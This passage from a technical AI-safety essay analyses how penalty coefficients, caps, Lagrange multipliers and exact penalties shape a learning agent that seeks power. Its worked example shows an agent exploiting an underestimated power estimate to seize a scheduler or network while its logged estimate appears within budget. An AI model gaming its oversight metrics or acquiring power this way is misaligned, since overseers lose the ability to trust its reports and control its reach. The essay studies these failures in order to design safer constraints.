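Earlier values of λ affect what a learner does, because training builds on behaviour it has already reinforced. This is why the AUP agents in SafeLife trained on a rising λ. Earlier values don't affect an ideal planner, because it compares every plan afresh.

Suppose an untrained agent attempts plan B and succeeds with probability q, but gains the same 2 units of power either way. The attempt scores 6q − 2λ on average, which beats doing nothing only if q is greater than λ/3. Training therefore favours attempting plan B only if more than one attempt in three succeeds at λ = 1, or more than one in thirty at λ = 0.1. The same calculation for plan C gives a threshold of λ/10, or one success in ten at λ = 1, so starting with a large λ would discourage an unskilled agent from plan B more than from plan C.

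Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, trained a team of agents on a StarCraft battle between two groups of eight soldiers. The cost of a battle is the number of soldiers the team loses, or all eight if any enemies remain at the end. The agents trained mostly in a simulator that was learned from real battles and predicted each battle's cost. Shmueli and Shperberg rescaled the reward and cost signals to the same spread, so a weight of 1 counts them equally.

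With a fixed weight of 0, the real cost averaged 5.28, and the team won 63% of battles. A weight of 1 reduced the cost to 1.75 and raised the win rate to 97%. With a weight of 5, the agents learned to avoid fighting, won nothing and incurred the maximum cost of 8. For an ideal planner with accurate estimates, raising the weight on cost could never increase the cost. Shmueli and Shperberg attribute the result to the high weight being applied before the system had learned the task. That is plausible, but none of the rules they compared on this battle introduced a weight of 5 only after the team could win.

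We can only guess which errors a learner will find on a rising schedule. An agent that settles on plan B while λ is near 0.6 may never try plan C, and would then keep to plan B until λ passed 3. But a slow rise could also give the agent time to become more skilled, so that it may be better at getting into the scheduler just as plan C becomes worthwhile.

### Capping the coefficient

In the example, λ has to exceed 0.5 to deter plan A, and a cap has to be below 0.667 to keep the agent from plan C. Designers who knew every plan's reward and estimated power could work out that the agent switches plans at 0.667, but not whether the switch was bad. A harmless plan with a reward of 5 and a true power of 0.5 would produce the same figures, and the designers would then want λ to exceed 0.667. The right cap depends on plan C's true power, which the estimator gets wrong.

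Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning already use caps, but for a different reason. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies a penalty factor by a constant whenever violations are too large, up to a fixed maximum. The justification is that above some finite threshold, the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one, so a larger factor is unnecessary. The cap therefore has to be above that threshold, but errors in the estimate also require it to be below a second threshold. In the example, a cap can meet both requirements only because the lower threshold, 0.5, is less than the upper one, 0.667. If plan C's estimated power were 0, no λ would lead the agent to choose plan B, so no cap would work.

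The way a multiplier is capped also affects how quickly it adjusts. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes an earlier method that used a tanh function to keep its multipliers between −1 and 1. Because tanh flattens near its limits, the multipliers adjusted slowly and stayed high for too long after the constraints were satisfied. The paper replaces tanh with clipping at −1 and 1. For a power penalty, the lower limit should be 0, because a negative λ would reward the agent for estimated power.

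A cap on λ is different from a cap on the penalty. Suppose designers keep λ at 0.6 but never let the penalty exceed 3. Plan B still incurs a penalty of 1.2 and scores 4.8. Plan A incurs 3 instead of 6, so it scores 7 and the agent takes over the network. Once a plan has 5 units of estimated power, more power adds nothing to the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal avoids this problem by bounding the task reward and leaving the penalty unbounded. Capping the penalty also doesn't deter plan C, whose penalty is already small.

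### Stopping when an independent measure gets worse

An independent measure of power can show designers where to cap λ. Suppose they raise λ from 0.4 to 0.6 and then 0.8, and an engineer counts the computers that the agent controls at each value. Suppose also that this count tracks true power, and that it is 10, then 2, then 9. The estimated power falls throughout, but the count rises at 0.8, so the designers go back to 0.6.

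This works only if the steps are small enough. With steps of 0.4, the designers would read 10 at λ = 0.4 and 9 at λ = 0.8. The reading would then stay at 9 until λ passed 10, when it would drop to 0. The measure would never rise, although a reading of 9 next to an estimate of 0.5 should still worry them.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used a similar idea on learned rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference answer, and the other measured whether the line had the same intent. They also scored the model on an average of several other measures of quality and diversity that were not part of the reward. As training pushed up either reward, this average score rose to a peak, which they call a proxy point,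 and then fell.

Moskovitz and colleagues then used adjustable weights to bring each reward up to its proxy point and hold it there. The equivalent for a power penalty would be to stop rewarding the agent for lowering its estimated power once the estimate reaches 2, since below that a lower estimate no longer means less power. They also found that the best combination of the two rewards differed from the proxy points found for each reward separately. Designers who penalise several kinds of power may therefore have to look for the limits jointly.

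Finding these points takes many evaluations. Moskovitz and colleagues either trained several agents and fitted a surface to the results, or had an algorithm search for better thresholds during a single run. Both methods use the separate evaluation to help select the agent, so that evaluation is no longer fully independent.

Suppose designers try eight equally safe settings, and the measure has random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the eight readings will be 1.42 below the true value on average. With 1,000 settings, the lowest will be 3.24 below on average. Measuring the chosen setting again would remove this bias, but it would not reveal a plan that the measure always misses. If the designers also add the measure to the agent's objective, it becomes part of the penalty estimator, and they need another measure to check it.

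### Letting the multiplier adapt

Instead of choosing λ, designers can choose a budget d for the penalty and let an algorithm find a λ that meets it. This is the Lagrangian method, and λ is then called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the algorithm updates λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (P̂ − d))

λ rises when the estimate is over budget and falls when it is under, and the step size η controls how fast it moves. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this kind of update as standard in constrained RLHF. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent typically learns separate value functions for reward and cost.

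Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.01 and the budget is 2. The agent begins with plan A, which is 8 over budget, so λ rises by 0.08 per update. After seven updates λ reaches 0.56 and the agent switches to plan B. Plan B's estimated power is exactly 2, so λ stays at 0.56. The advantage over a large fixed λ is that λ rises only as far as the budget requires.

With a budget of 1, plan B is 1 over, so λ keeps rising past 0.667 and the agent switches to plan C, whose estimated power of 0.5 is within the budget. If the designers ruled out every plan over the budget, the agent would choose plan C and stay with it. Under the update rule, λ falls slowly while the agent follows plan C, until the agent switches back to plan B and λ rises again. Over time the agent spends two-thirds of its updates on plan C. Its estimated power averages 1, which meets the budget, but its true power averages 6.7.

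The algorithm can't detect this, because it adjusts λ using the same estimate that the agent exploits. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trains a small language model to be helpful while keeping its average harmfulness cost below a limit. Each answer's reward falls by λ times its cost. If the model found harmful answers with a low cost score, the average cost would fall and the constraint would appear satisfied.

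*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) makes a different criticism, that Lagrangian methods guarantee safety only on average over training, while developers have to deploy a single version because they can't average the parameters of a large model. In the example with a budget of 1, a version picked at random would have a two-in-three chance of following plan C.

#### Budgets that no plan can meet

A constant error in the power estimate is harmless when λ is fixed, but it changes an adaptive λ. Suppose the estimator rates every plan's power 1 unit too high, including that of doing nothing, and the budget is 0.5. No plan can meet the budget, so λ rises forever. With η = 0.01, the agent follows plan C for about 930 updates, while λ rises from 0.667 to 10, and then does nothing. As λ rises further, any action that the estimator rated even slightly below doing nothing would become more and more attractive.

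Theorems about these methods exclude such budgets. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) assumes that some policy stays below every limit by a margin δ, which is known as Slater's condition. This condition puts a ceiling on the multiplier that the budget requires. Let U\* be the highest reward available within the budget, allowing the agent to choose plans at random, and let λ\* be the multiplier at which no plan's score, U − λ\*(P̂ − d), exceeds U\*. A plan x₀ that is under budget by δ scores U(x₀) + λ\*δ, so

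λ\* ≤ [U\* − U(x₀)] / δ

With a budget of 2, doing nothing is 2 under budget and U\* is 6, so λ\* is at most 3. Designers could cap λ at 3 and still enforce the budget, but this cap is far too high to keep an agent from choosing plan C if λ gets near it. A cap of 0.6 would keep the agent on plan B even with the budget of 1, but the logs would show it permanently over budget, and the designers might be tempted to fix that by raising the cap.

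With several budgets, an action can violate one constraint and still score well by satisfying another by a wide margin. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026) points out this problem, even though it proves that the multipliers stay bounded in its setting. Underestimates can produce the same effect. If one budget covers computers and another covers money, an agent whose spending is underestimated can appear to be far below the money budget and get credit that offsets the penalty for exceeding the computer budget.

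#### Using measured cost to set the multiplier

Shmueli and Shperberg train their agents on the simulator's predicted cost, but adjust the multiplier using the cost measured in real episodes. This matters because the simulator underestimated the cost in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third in the two settings they report in detail. They prove that if the multiplier settles, it settles where the real cost meets the limit.

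λ may not settle. Suppose the designers in the example use true power to update λ, with a budget of 2, but still penalise the agent for estimated power. If η is 0.01, λ reaches 0.56 and stays there, as before. If η is 0.1, the first update takes λ from 0 to 0.8 and the agent chooses plan C. Its true power is then 7 over budget, so λ rises quickly to about 10, where the agent starts to alternate between plan C and doing nothing. It controls the scheduler in about two-ninths of updates, so its true power averages 2.

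Updating λ from the faulty estimate would have worked better here. The estimate would have shown plan C as under budget, so λ would have fallen from 0.8 to 0.65 and the agent would have settled on plan B. When the agent is exploiting an error, a higher λ increases what the agent gains from it, so measuring the violation correctly doesn't help if the algorithm responds by raising λ. If the estimator put plan C's power at 0, λ would rise for ever and the agent would never leave plan C. Shmueli and Shperberg describe a similar case, in which the cost predictor misses an unsafe action completely and the multiplier grows without limit while the policy stays unsafe.

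Their experiments went better than this. In the StarCraft battle, a multiplier based on predicted cost reached 0.22 and left a real cost of 2.49. One based on measured cost reached 0.54 and left a real cost of 2.05. With three runs each, that difference in cost is within the spread between runs. Neither multiplier met the cost limit of zero. A faster controller, which reacted to the current violation as well as the running total of violations, pushed the weight past 8 almost immediately and ended with the same failure as the fixed weight of 5.

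On a simulated two-legged robot with a speed limit, the measured-cost multiplier rose too slowly, leaving the cost at 3.6 times the limit. A fixed weight of 1 met the limit in all six runs with about the same reward. On both tasks, a heavier weight on a learned cost estimate reduced the real cost, which is evidence against the view that larger weights generally lead to exploitation. But the learned simulator kept training on real episodes in which the environment reported the true cost, so it could correct errors that the agents exploited, and a power estimator rarely gets such corrections.

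#### Why learned costs tend to be too low

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared learned cost values with averages over 1,000 episodes for a Lagrangian method and a method without a multiplier. In both, the learned values were consistently too low during training. When an agent is over its limit, training favours the actions with the lowest estimated costs, and these are disproportionately actions whose costs are underestimated. If ten actions all have a true cost of 2, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lowest estimate will average 1.23.

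Gao and colleagues correct the estimate instead of the multiplier. Their method stores unsafe states and adds an extra penalty to states that resemble them. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains several penalty estimators and uses their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation, so the agent incurs a higher penalty where they disagree. Either method might help with plan C. But the first works only if someone has recorded control of a scheduler as unsafe, and the second works only if the estimators disagree about it, which they may not if they were all trained on the same examples.

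### Penalising only what exceeds a limit

The large λ is dangerous because the agent gains from every reduction in estimated power, however low the estimate already is. An alternative is to penalise only the part above a limit:

score(x) = U(x) − κ × max(0, P̂(x) − d)

With a limit of 2, plan A scores 10 − 8κ, while plans B, C and N incur no penalty and score 6, 5 and 0. The agent chooses plan B for every κ above 0.5. Raising κ never makes plan C more attractive than plan B, because neither is penalized and C's low estimate therefore gives it no advantage.

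This is called an exact penalty because a finite coefficient gives the same solution as a strict limit. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that κ is large enough if it is at least the largest Lagrange multiplier of the constrained problem. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves a similar result when κ is strictly greater than the multiplier, the reward is concave, the cost is convex and Slater's condition holds. With a finite list of plans, a large enough κ works even if the reward is not concave or the cost is not convex. If plan A earned 50, no ordinary λ would make the agent choose plan B, but with a limit of 2, any κ above 5.5 would.

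The penalty's sharp corner at the limit matters because smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, usually match the strict limit only as the coefficient goes to infinity, as *CSPO* (2026) explains. Suppose the agent could seize computers one at a time, gaining 0.5 units of reward for each unit of power above 2. It would stop at 2 + 0.25/κ with a squared penalty, which is always over the limit, and at 2 with the exact penalty. *CSPO* also warns that penalty methods often need large coefficients, which can make training noisier and the agent too cautious.

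Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *L3Ms Lagrange Large Language Models*, use a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that rises steeply near the limit. The barrier gets steeper during training as a parameter μ falls. With k constraints, the effective multiplier can never exceed 1/(kμ), so the schedule also works as a rising cap. They found that ordinary learned multipliers were very sensitive to the learning rate and satisfied the constraints by more than necessary, which somewhat reduced task performance. Their barrier met the constraints with slightly better task performance. But they checked the helpfulness and harmlessness constraints with the same learned rewards used in training, so we can't tell from the experiment whether training exploited errors in those rewards.

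The barrier also rewards the agent a little for staying well below the limit, which matters early in training. With a limit of 2 and μ = 1, plan B scores 5 under their formula and plan C scores 5.41. At μ = 0.1, plan B scores 5.44 and plan C scores 5.04. An ideal planner would choose plan B once μ had fallen to 0.1, but a learner might already have settled on plan C while μ was high.

A limit on the average cost gives less protection than a limit on each plan's cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* penalises a language model only when its expected cost exceeds a threshold. Whenever the average is over the threshold, an answer with an underestimated cost still earns full credit for appearing to lower it. Dhillon and colleagues also use averages, and say that limits on every response are hard to enforce in practice.

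The choice of limit still depends on the estimator. With a limit of 1, plan B scores 6 − κ, and the agent switches to plan C once κ exceeds 1. Any limit from 2 to just below 10 leads to plan B if κ is large enough, so designers have a much wider range to choose from than they do with λ. But if plan C earned 7 instead of 5, the agent would choose it under any limit from 2 up to 10 once κ was large enough. Plan C's estimate would be within the limit, so no value of κ could deter the agent.
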